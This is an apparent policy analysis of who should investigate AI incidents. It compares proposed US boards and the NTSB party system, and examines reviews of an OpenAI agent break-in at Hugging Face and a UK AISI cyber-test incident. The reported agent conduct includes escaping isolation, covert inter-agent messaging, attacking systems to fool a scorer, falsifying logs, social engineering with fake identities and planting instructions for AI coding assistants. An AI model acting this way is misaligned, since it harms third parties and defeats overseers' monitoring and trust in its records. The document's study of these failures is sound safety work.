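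The Department of Homeland Security has favoured this location before. Its *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have had the homeland security secretary establish an earlier review board within the department. The choice is practical because CISA already deals with the victims of cyber-attacks, and a new board could use CISA's offices and contacts. Committee politics may also matter, since the ROOT CAUSE Act came from members of the House Homeland Security Committee, which oversees CISA but not the Commerce Department.

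Senator Ed Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, introduced in September 2026, is closer to the NTSB model. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes an independent, non-regulatory board of five members that could issue subpoenas and would have to publish its findings. The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*.

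Markey's board would also examine near misses and run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting them. Its remit expressly includes breakdowns in regulatory oversight and in the response to an incident, so it wouldn't have to justify asking what the government did. But it would still be mainly a cyber board focused on federal systems and critical infrastructure, and a break-in at a company such as Hugging Face might not always qualify.

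A board created to address AI risk would not necessarily investigate incidents. U.S. Senator Mark Warner's proposed *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Its members would come from NIST, the Commerce Department, CISA, the National Security Agency and the Treasury, along with outside experts, some from AI companies. The board would develop technical evaluations and best practices. NIST would separately collect voluntary incident reports, but the board's listed duties don't include investigating them.

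The conflict-of-interest rule in Warner's bill may not stop members from reviewing their own work. It would keep them out of any decision from which they or their employer would "directly and materially benefit". That covers an engineer whose company sells the model under discussion, but it is much less clear that it covers a NIST official who designed a test and would prefer not to find out that it was bad. An investigation board needs a rule that covers members' earlier work as well as their financial interests.

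Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, though sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). This probably helps Markey's version more than the ROOT CAUSE Act, although the latter has a Democratic co-sponsor.

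House Democrats also plan to investigate AI companies, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026). Congressional inquiries can obtain documents and embarrass executives, but they are a poor substitute for a safety investigation because their purpose is partly to assign blame.

### What the institute would do for the board

The institute's first job as adviser would be to rerun the incident. The board would secure the logs and the exact version of the model, then write down its questions, such as whether the agent would have left its test environment if the instructions had forbidden it to. The institute would build a replica of the environment, run the episode many times with and without the new instruction, and give the board the results and the code. The board would use the results to judge what caused the incident.

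The institute could also lend staff to read logs, or to sit in on interviews and notice when an engineer's answer made no technical sense. If it had secure computing, it could provide that for cases that required the model's weights. CAISI has none, so in the United States the work might have to take place on the developer's premises with the board's staff watching.

American law already has a model for this kind of help. The NTSB's statute lets it use the staff, equipment and facilities of other federal agencies, with or without paying for them. A small institute like CAISI would have a reason to recommend fewer reruns if it had to pay for several hundred itself.

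The board and the institute would have to settle the terms for lending staff before an incident. NTSB investigators were in Portland, Oregon, examining an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 Max 9 less than 22 hours after a door plug blew out in flight. A board that began negotiating for staff after an AI incident could easily lose weeks. The agreement should specify how quickly staff will arrive, whether the institute can recall them when a new model needs testing, and what information they may take back. Developers may object if an engineer reads their confidential logs during an investigation and then uses them to design the institute's next evaluation.

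Any institute staff who tested the model before release would be witnesses, because the board will want their results, notes and an account of what they told the developer. They shouldn't also run the experiments.

### The companies inside a transport investigation

The NTSB is independent of the Department of Transportation, but it relies on outside help because it deals with more than 1,200 aviation events a year and its aviation office has about 120 people. Under what it calls the party system, outside organisations take part in an investigation and supply people and technical knowledge. By law the FAA is always a party. Aircraft manufacturers can be parties too, including the maker of the aircraft that crashed.

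The parties sign a statement agreeing to cooperate and to follow the board's policies, and they may not withhold from the board any information they obtain during the investigation. The parties can do much of the physical work. Featherston and Sterman found that between 2015 and 2023, the board sent none of its own investigators to at least 21.8% of fatal aviation accidents in an average year. That average is considerably higher because of the pandemic year of 2020, when the board sent none to 77.3%.

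In 2000 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, found that the system worked well enough in most cases. But RAND thought that tension between the board and the FAA, or the prospect of lawsuits, could compromise an investigation. A manufacturer that expects a bereaved family to sue would benefit if the board blamed pilot error. RAND concluded that the conflict "may jeopardize, or be perceived to jeopardize, the integrity" of the board's work.

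John Goglia, a former member of the board, thinks investigators who don't go to the scene can miss critical details, and that FAA staff are not an adequate replacement. Featherston and Sterman describe a crash near Buffalo, New York, in October 2020 that killed the lawyer Steve Barnes and his niece. The board, citing the pandemic, sent nobody to the scene, and its staff looked at the recovered wreckage about six weeks later. It eventually attributed the crash to the pilot's loss of control "for undetermined reasons".

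Joe Sedor, the chief technical adviser in the board's aviation office, rejects the criticism. "We do not delegate the investigation," he said, meaning that the board keeps official control whoever is at the scene. He also said the board lost no information by staying away from the Buffalo crash. That may be true, since some crashes leave too little evidence for anyone to use, but he can't be sure what an investigator would have noticed on the first day.

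An AI board would probably have to use something like the party system, because nobody outside a developer knows its training methods and internal tools well enough to interpret every record. It would also depend on developers more than an aviation board depends on manufacturers. Investigators can usually visit a crash site without the manufacturer's help, but the evidence from an AI incident is mostly on machines belonging to the developer or a firm it has hired. The developer will also often have begun its own investigation before it tells anybody.

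The board would have an advantage over the NTSB because it can copy digital evidence. If a developer's engineers analyse the logs and blame a misconfigured network, the board can later give the same logs to someone else and see whether they agree. Nobody can do that with wreckage that a party has already taken apart. The board would lose this advantage if the developer chose which logs to copy, so it should take a complete set before letting the developer help with the analysis.

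### Whether a borrowed expert compromises the board

The NTSB's party system suggests that a board can take help from an organisation with a stake in the outcome. The FAA takes part in every aviation investigation, including those in which the NTSB may end up criticising it. This is tolerable because the NTSB has its own investigators who can tell when the FAA's account is incomplete.

An AI board with no technical staff would be in a much worse position, because it couldn't check the institute's reports. Even if its members had secure terms, their own budget and a separate building, the institute would in practice decide what caused an incident. So the board needs some experts permanently on its payroll, even though such people are scarce and the institutes would not want to lose them. Perhaps five to ten would be enough at first. They wouldn't have to do every rerun, but they would have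 to write the test plan and notice any gaps in it.

An institute could most easily influence the result of an investigation through the test plan, and could do so without meaning to. Its staff know how to test models, so they will suggest tests of the model. They are less likely to suggest testing whether their own evaluation before release could have caught the fault, so only the board can be relied on to ask for that test.

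Staff on loan also go back to their old jobs. Someone who helps show that the institute missed a dangerous behaviour will soon be working again for the director who has to explain the failure to ministers. The board could refuse anyone who had worked on the model in question and publish the names of the staff it borrowed. But CAISI has a few dozen people, so refusing those who had worked on the model might exclude nearly everyone with the right knowledge.

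Alternatively, AISI could help an American board and CAISI a British one. This would remove much of the personal awkwardness, but it depends on governments letting foreign officials see confidential and perhaps classified material. That looks unlikely after Trump's request in September 2026 to delay sharing new models with UK testers.

The board's reliance on the institute matters more for some tasks than for others. If the institute runs an experiment 200 times and hands over the code, another team with the same model and environment can repeat it and has a fair chance of finding any bias in the set-up. That kind of check isn't possible for a judgement about whether an earlier evaluation was careful enough, so the board's own members and staff should make that judgement, and the board should be free to publish it without the institute's approval.

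When the institute was running the agents, as AISI was in July 2026, the board should take its records and testimony but not borrow its staff. A British board would then lose its main source of expertise in the kind of case that most needs a separate board, and would have to seek help from private reviewers or the developers.

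## The case for leaving investigation to developers and private reviewers

A separate board would sometimes need help from private reviewers or developers, and they might be able to do the whole job themselves. After an incident, the developer already has the logs and the staff who ran the model. It can also invite an outside reviewer, such as METR or Redwood Research. The institutes would stay out of investigations and keep testing models.

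The main argument for leaving investigation to developers and private reviewers is that it keeps developers candid with the institutes. Institutes learn most when developers share information freely, and an engineer will talk less freely about a model's odd behaviour to an evaluator who might later investigate an incident the model caused. The institute could end up learning a lot about a few incidents and less about every model. Supporters can also argue that new institutes should not take on duties faster than they can staff them, since mishandling a first investigation would do lasting damage to their reputation.

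Few people have published this argument in full. The closest arguments come from OpenAI and the British government, and both are mainly about testing. OpenAI defends an evaluator that can't block releases, and British ministers defend voluntary tests. Neither argues directly that an institute shouldn't investigate incidents.

### OpenAI's blueprint and the British government's position

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes making CAISI a permanent institution with more money and authority. The law would eventually require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards, but the developer would decide whether to release the model and would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

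OpenAI's blueprint would give CAISI these duties in stages, after it had the staff, funding and secure computing to carry them out. This is sensible for such a small agency, but the blueprint sets no timetable, and OpenAI has something to gain from delay because CAISI would eventually evaluate it. The blueprint gives CAISI no explicit role in investigating incidents, though it leaves room for new responsibilities later.

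OpenAI's blueprint calls for developers to report "critical safety incidents involving deployed models". Five weeks later, OpenAI's own agents began the activity that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and most of them ran on a research model that the company never meant to release. A law with that wording might have missed the incident. The blueprint also proposes periodic private assessments of powerful models in internal use, which might have found the weak monitoring, but only if one had taken place in time. OpenAI also writes that private companies shouldn't set the rules alone, so it would be unfair to call the plan a plea for self-regulation.

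British ministers have a different reason for keeping AISI's work voluntary. In July 2025 the government was asked in writing whether it would give AISI statutory powers. Feryal Clark, replying for the technology department, didn't mention AISI but said that expert regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use", according to UK Parliament. This approach makes sense for a diagnostic tool in a hospital, which health regulators already know how to supervise. It helps much less when agents escape from a test inside a developer, because there is no customer or obvious regulator.

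By August 2026, Narayan, the AI minister, was defending voluntary testing but declining to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). On 8 July he had told Parliament that AISI was already getting the main recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. That was a reasonable argument against compulsory testing at the time, although the access proved less secure in September. It has little bearing on who should investigate incidents.

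### How OpenAI investigated itself

The Hugging Face incident is the main test of this position so far. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of AI agents' hacking ability, with safeguards reduced. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they left messages for each other in an internal software store and got onto the internet through it. Between 11 and 13 July they used exposed credentials and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face's systems.

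Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. It found evidence that its agents might be responsible only on 20 July, while following up an internal alert from the day before. It disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, is fairly candid about the warnings the company missed. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents overloaded the software store and it went down. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet. The leaders in charge of the response had not understood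 what the messages between agents meant.

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, points out that no federal rule required OpenAI to report any of this. An outsider could easily have missed the observation in May, which OpenAI's own staff had not passed on to the right people. The company deserves some credit for reporting it, and supporters of voluntary investigation can fairly count that in their favour.

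OpenAI could also examine how it had trained the model, which was not the outside reviewers' task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. The company thinks the messages began because agents carried over a habit of working together from their training on other tasks. The test made the problem worse because it included tasks that may have had no solution, and agents mostly sought help with those. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

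A good investigator would want all of this work on causes, but OpenAI chose what to include. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that it left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. She also found Hugging Face's own account, published a month earlier, more technical, with code and evidence from its systems. An outside victim has its own records, which make it harder for a developer to give a misleading account. When agents damage only the developer's own systems, there may be no such check.

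### What OpenAI gave the outside reviewers

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to review how the agents had behaved. Their joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), describes the terms of the review in unusual detail. Two people from METR and one from Redwood did the work. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

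On 29 July, the two sides agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they collaborated or hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, which was whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

The review was meant to take two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and added about 200 more when the reviewers asked for broader data. The reviewers also got a full copy of the message board late on the last day. They weren't sure the transcripts were complete, so on a second visit, in early August, they picked messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Most of those agents were missing. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated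 that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

It then invited the reviewers back for another two days and gave them a much larger set of transcripts, chosen by a simple search that the reviewers could inspect. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and had spoken with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR estimates that the final set covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

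If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the reviewers would have had transcripts of less than a third of that activity. They would also have missed one of their most important findings, because they learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. OpenAI deserves credit for letting them come back, but it was free to refuse, and the reviewers could then have done little except report the refusal.

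### What the reviewers found

Several of the findings went beyond what OpenAI (2026) said when it first disclosed the incident in July. OpenAI had said that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers days before the attack, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the answers the wrong way. Most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

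The agents were wrong about the scorer, since OpenAI's version made no such check. OpenAI's August account also describes this mistake, and OpenAI says the outside review informed its analysis. The correction matters for prevention because a developer that believed the first explanation might have secured the answers more carefully but left the agents with the same reason to attack.

The reviewers also found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents often recognised in their written reasoning that they were acting outside their task. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them tried to.

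Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another or altered the output. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, and it saw no sign that the agents were trying to deceive people rather than the scorer. Still, OpenAI had given the reviewers those transcripts in good faith, so a developer's honesty does not guarantee accurate records. Any future investigator will have to check whether an agent could have changed its own logs.

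### What they could not check

OpenAI limited the review to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the records the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. The review therefore excluded the message boards in May and the period from 14 to 19 July, when agents took control of parts of OpenAI's research systems. The reviewers had no mandate to ask how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate.

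The alert of 27 June shows how much the choice of questions matters. It falls within the agreed dates, but none of the seven questions covers what OpenAI's staff did, including why they let the test continue. A safety investigator would want to interview the people on call, find out what they knew about the warnings in May, and ask whether they would have got into trouble for stopping a test. The outside reviewers examined the agents, and OpenAI examined its own conduct. OpenAI did hire the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but lists it among the experts retained to assist its outside lawyers. That role is different from an independent inquiry that publishes its own conclusions.

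OpenAI's planned repairs are also largely unverified. For instance, OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking the report's claims was outside the agreed scope.

The reviewers couldn't run the main research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had blocked access to it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. So the reviewers could read what the agents had done but couldn't change one instruction and see whether the same model would do it again. They had good evidence about motives but much weaker evidence about which change would have prevented the attack.

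There was also far too much material for three people to read in six days. The reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. METR reports that its analysis often favored the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it didn't make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under a falsely innocent description. The reviewers caught no outright lies, but weren't confident that they would have. Government investigators with the same transcripts would also need AI help. Having another developer's model repeat some of the analysis would help, but it would require permission to show that model OpenAI's confidential records.

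OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report before publication. The private version had more than a hundred direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and the reviewers paraphrased some of the others. They said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it.

### The institutes' absence

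Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have taken part in the investigation. OpenAI's account of its response lists Hugging Face, the maker of the software store, CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research, but no government institute. Its July disclosure mentions AISI only for an earlier evaluation of what GPT-5.6 Sol and other models could do. One of the institutes may have helped privately, though OpenAI had little reason to keep that secret.

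A shortage of staff doesn't explain the institutes' absence very well. Three people carried out the outside review, and even CAISI could probably have spared three for a few weeks. The AI analysis would have been harder to pay for, since it cost $400,000, or 4% of the $10m Congress gives CAISI each year. AISI had more money and staff, but by the end of July it had an incident of its own to deal with. Limited staffing is a better argument against making an institute investigate every incident, or against giving it a case as broad as the one OpenAI handled internally.

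### Whether this would work again

An obvious objection is that the developer controls the review. OpenAI set the dates, agreed to the questions, supplied the records and decided how often the reviewers could return. It could also have ended the review at any point. A developer with more to hide could give reviewers two days and eighty transcripts, then announce that independent experts had investigated the incident.

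Supporters of private review can reply that METR's review was fast and its report is public. The 91-page report came out four weeks after METR and OpenAI agreed the terms. A full NTSB investigation commonly takes a year or more, but METR calls its answers preliminary, so the fairer comparison is with the short preliminary reports that the NTSB usually issues within about a month. METR's report is far more detailed than those. OpenAI had also agreed at the start that the reviewers could describe the scope and terms of their work, which is why outsiders know about most of the limits discussed here.

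METR also provides some of the best evidence for the argument about candour. In a footnote, it explains that its work depends on good relations with companies. The reviewers knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An institute with a duty to investigate would have more cause to worry about scaring developers away than these reviewers, who have no powers.

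The same footnote is also a reason to doubt that voluntary review is enough. A reviewer who needs an invitation to investigate the next incident has to consider how the developer will react to this report. METR disclosed that pressure, but another reviewer might not. An investigator with a legal right to the evidence would have less need to stay on good terms with the developer. Whether the investigator is public or private matters little here. If an AISI team had investigated at OpenAI by invitation, on the terms METR accepted, it would have had the same gaps in its evidence and much the same reason to be tactful.

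The circumstances were also unusually favourable. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, and OpenAI had admitted responsibility before the reviewers arrived. OpenAI had a lot to gain from an outside report and no realistic way to keep the incident secret. These conditions wouldn't hold if agents took over part of a developer's own network and nobody outside noticed. Covino and colleagues think that even the Hugging Face incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in state laws. So the case shows that a voluntary review can be good, but it is weak evidence that the next incident will get one.

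Developers could make the arrangement more dependable by agreeing to terms in advance. For example, they could promise to let the reviewer decide which dates and records matter, to preserve a copy of the model for supervised reruns, and to let the reviewer say publicly if the developer refuses a request. They would also need more reviewers, because METR, which also plans a review of AISI, can't send the same few people to every developer that has an incident. Even with these terms, a company could still break its promises if an incident were embarrassing enough.

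### Why an auditor is not an investigator

The White House has also backed a form of private scrutiny. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI's blueprint would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

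An auditor checks whether a company meets a standard, while an investigator works back from an event to its causes, which may include a flaw in the standard itself.

Suppose an auditor had visited OpenAI on 1 July 2026 to check whether it monitored its test environments and had staff on call to respond to alerts. The auditor would have found records that a monitoring tool had raised an alert four days earlier, that responders had traced it to a particular test, and that the on-call staff had made a decision. The company could have passed that part of the audit while the agents still controlled the software store. An investigator who arrived a month later would have started with the break-in, found the same alert and asked why the staff had made the wrong decision.

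Audits would still help an investigator, because they could establish before an incident that a developer keeps complete logs, stores them where agents can't alter them and knows which version of a model it is running. But the auditor who approved those controls shouldn't lead the inquiry after they fail, because it would be reviewing its own work. If the developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as it would under OpenAI's blueprint, the auditor has a commercial reason to avoid finding that its earlier audit missed something.

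## Can the institutes do the technical work?

AISI has publicly investigated one incident, which arose from its own testing. In July 2026, AI agents in that testing went onto the open internet and tried to trick strangers into accepting malicious code. AISI published a first account within about a week and an experimental study of the causes on 23 October. These two publications are the best public evidence on whether an institute has the technical skill to investigate, but the case was unusually easy because AISI already had the records.

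### The July incident

The tests took place on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of data called a flag. UK AISI was comparing a new range with an existing one and ran seven models on them 122 times in all. According to its *Incident Report*, virtual machines isolated the agents from the institute's other systems. But AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber filters and left internet access open, so the agents could get online without breaking out of anything.

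In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions beyond the limits of the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions belonged to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so these weren't 19 separate incidents.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people and hid instructions where their AI coding assistants might follow them. One agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

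None of the serious attempts worked. A maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that several attempts came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being watchful.

The other five models took no such actions in a combined 44 runs. This is weak evidence that they were safer. If AISI divided the runs evenly, each model had about nine, and a model that took such actions in 28% of runs would have about a 5% chance of taking none in nine runs.

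The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it three days later, on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then responded quickly, reading the agent's records within minutes and, within an hour of the alert, ending every run and isolating the machines. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the main agent kept attacking until it had used up its allowance of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), so the shutdown may not have interrupted the attack.

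AISI then reviewed all 122 runs with automated searches and expert reading, and started on its older tests. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, containing close to four million messages. Such searches can miss incidents. Anthropic wrote in its September analysis of its own break-ins that it found a fourth in August, in a group of transcripts its first search had overlooked.

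### The causes AISI named

The full technical report runs to 35 pages and gives five possible contributing factors, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In its shorter public account, UK AISI starts with the agents' persistence. They had a difficult task and kept looking for a way through. Most of the other causes were AISI's own choices:

- AISI wrote some of the task instructions wrongly, so that the agent had reason to think no permitted solution existed. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of ten runs with faulty instructions. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct, so this can't be the whole explanation.
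- AISI had left the internet open so that agents could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.
- The monitoring that caught the agent was general security monitoring. AISI had nothing built to watch the evaluation as it ran, which might have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.
- AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

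The list is frank. AISI could have put nearly all the blame on Mythos 5, and many readers would have accepted that. But the list has less detail on how AISI made its decisions. The public account doesn't cover who should have reconsidered internet access or whether anyone had suggested doing so. Those are questions to ask staff in interviews.

AISI's remedies address the causes fairly directly. It is adding finer network controls, live monitoring, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

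### Rebuilding the episode

AISI's first account left open whether the agent, Mythos 5, knew it was attacking real people. In its written reasoning, the agent had called them "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it believed that, AISI mostly needed to fix its test environment, but if it didn't, there was also something wrong with the model.

Six AISI researchers set out to test this. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, describe a method that relies on compaction. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so during a very long task it periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from the summary. An investigator who edits that summary can change what the model knows and leave the rest of the situation alone. The experiment had five steps:

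1. The researchers took the record of the worst run up to the point where the agent was about to submit the malicious code, and produced the summary it would have continued from.
2. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones.
3. They added up to 16 clarifications. Some of these said that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that its apparent link to the exercise was a coincidence, and that the attack would affect real people.
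4. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access made up a realistic reply to each command, using the original records where it could.
5. Separately, they asked the model direct questions, including whether the maintainer was real and whether the attack would hurt anybody.

They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from zero to 16 clarifications, for a total of 225 runs per model and 2,250 across the ten models in the full comparison. They counted a run as a continued attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the maintainer.

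AISI's researchers had the models' full written reasoning. Developers often release only a summary of it, written by a second model. When the researchers ran the experiment with summarised reasoning, 15% to 45% of transcripts, depending on the model, contained text refusing to continue the task. They think these refusals came from the summarising model. An investigator who had only the summaries might have concluded that the agent had objected to the attack it was carrying out.

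### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 samples that contained the full set of clarifications, even though the clarifications changed its answers to direct questions. With about four in place, it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model, in capitals, not to attack. That reduced the attacks to 3 in 25 samples. The result bears on one of AISI's choices, because it suggests that an explicit prohibition would have prevented most attacks like this but not all. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. The test is also indirect, since the prohibition appeared in the model's notes rather than its original instructions, and the attack was already under way.

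Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, given in 90% of answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 took this as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, but many human programmers keep such files. In 12% of answers, it argued that dates in 2026 showed the environment was fake, even though the year was 2026.

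The researchers also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn in the 25 runs with all the clarifications. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated. Nothing it had seen seems to justify the change. Another model, Anthropic's Opus 5, judged that the new evidence counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, and for a link in only one.

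Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engages in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. Their main arguments are that all the bad reasons it gave favoured carrying on, and that less capable Anthropic models gave fewer of them, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

The second argument is weaker than it looks. The maintainer was real, so a model that said so had good evidence to cite and little need for bad reasons. A model that tends to think everything is an exercise would make the same one-sided errors. Separating the two explanations would require a case in which the model could finish its task only by concluding that somebody was real.

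Better support comes from Anthropic's September analysis, which covers an earlier incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results that the agent had seen, one at a time and without the history. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the agent had been in the middle of its task. Since the model and the evidence were the same, the history must have affected how it read the evidence. (Part of the history was innocent. The instructions had told the agent, wrongly, that it had no internet access.)

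### Whether other models would do the same

In AISI's main comparison of seven models, six often continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, didn't attack. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in just three cases: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

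All these models were continuing an attack that Mythos 5 had planned. To see whether they would start one themselves, the researchers built a second test with 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each began with a summary of many failed attempts to solve the task. The researchers recorded how far the model went, from looking into someone unconnected to the exercise to trying to deliver malicious code to that person.

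| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
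| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but mostly because it didn't see how to, so its zero offers little reassurance about a more capable successor. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, since it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs. AISI gave the models tasks on which everything had already failed, so the 60% for Mythos 5 doesn't estimate how often it attacks strangers in ordinary cyber tests. In the original tests, it took unsanctioned actions of any kind in 21% of its runs.

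The newer Anthropic models may have low rates because they behave better or because they recognise that they are being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, and the later Anthropic models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

AISI built this test to find out whether the behaviour in its July incident was more widespread, and had already used it by the time it published the investigation. In September 2026 it reported using the test to check whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target relies on. So within about two months, an incident involving mostly an Anthropic model had led to a test of a new OpenAI model. This is a good example of what an institute can gain from both investigating incidents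 and testing models.

However, the Astra result is hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning included the correct statement that the replies to its commands were fabricated. The attacks still went beyond Astra's instructions, but a model might behave differently towards a real person than when it has correctly identified that nobody is there. For this reason, AISI left Astra out of the main results of its replay experiment.

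AISI could move quickly partly because it had the right people before the incident. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), published in April, described simulated tests of whether models would sabotage safety research at an AI company. Four of its five authors also worked on both the Astra test and the July investigation. They are evidently good at this, but if the same four people are needed for both new evaluations and incidents, AISI has less spare capacity than you would expect from its more than 100 technical staff.

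### Anthropic's separate analysis

Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses of the July incident on the same day. Anthropic also reran the worst episode from a chosen point in the transcript. Mythos 5 started the attack on the open-source project in 83% of these reruns, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

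In AISI's replay, by contrast, most models often attacked. This is probably because the replay began with the attack well advanced, whereas Kumari's figures are for models initiating the attack. Most models seem to rarely begin such an attack but often continue one that they find in their own notes. XenoSpectrum's account of the two studies is consistent with this, reporting that models that recognised the harm early attacked less and that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. If this pattern holds, it would be worth checking an agent's notes whenever it resumes a long task.

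Anthropic also examined the other eight Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of them the agent repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password, and in five it tried to plant instructions for an AI that might review its code.

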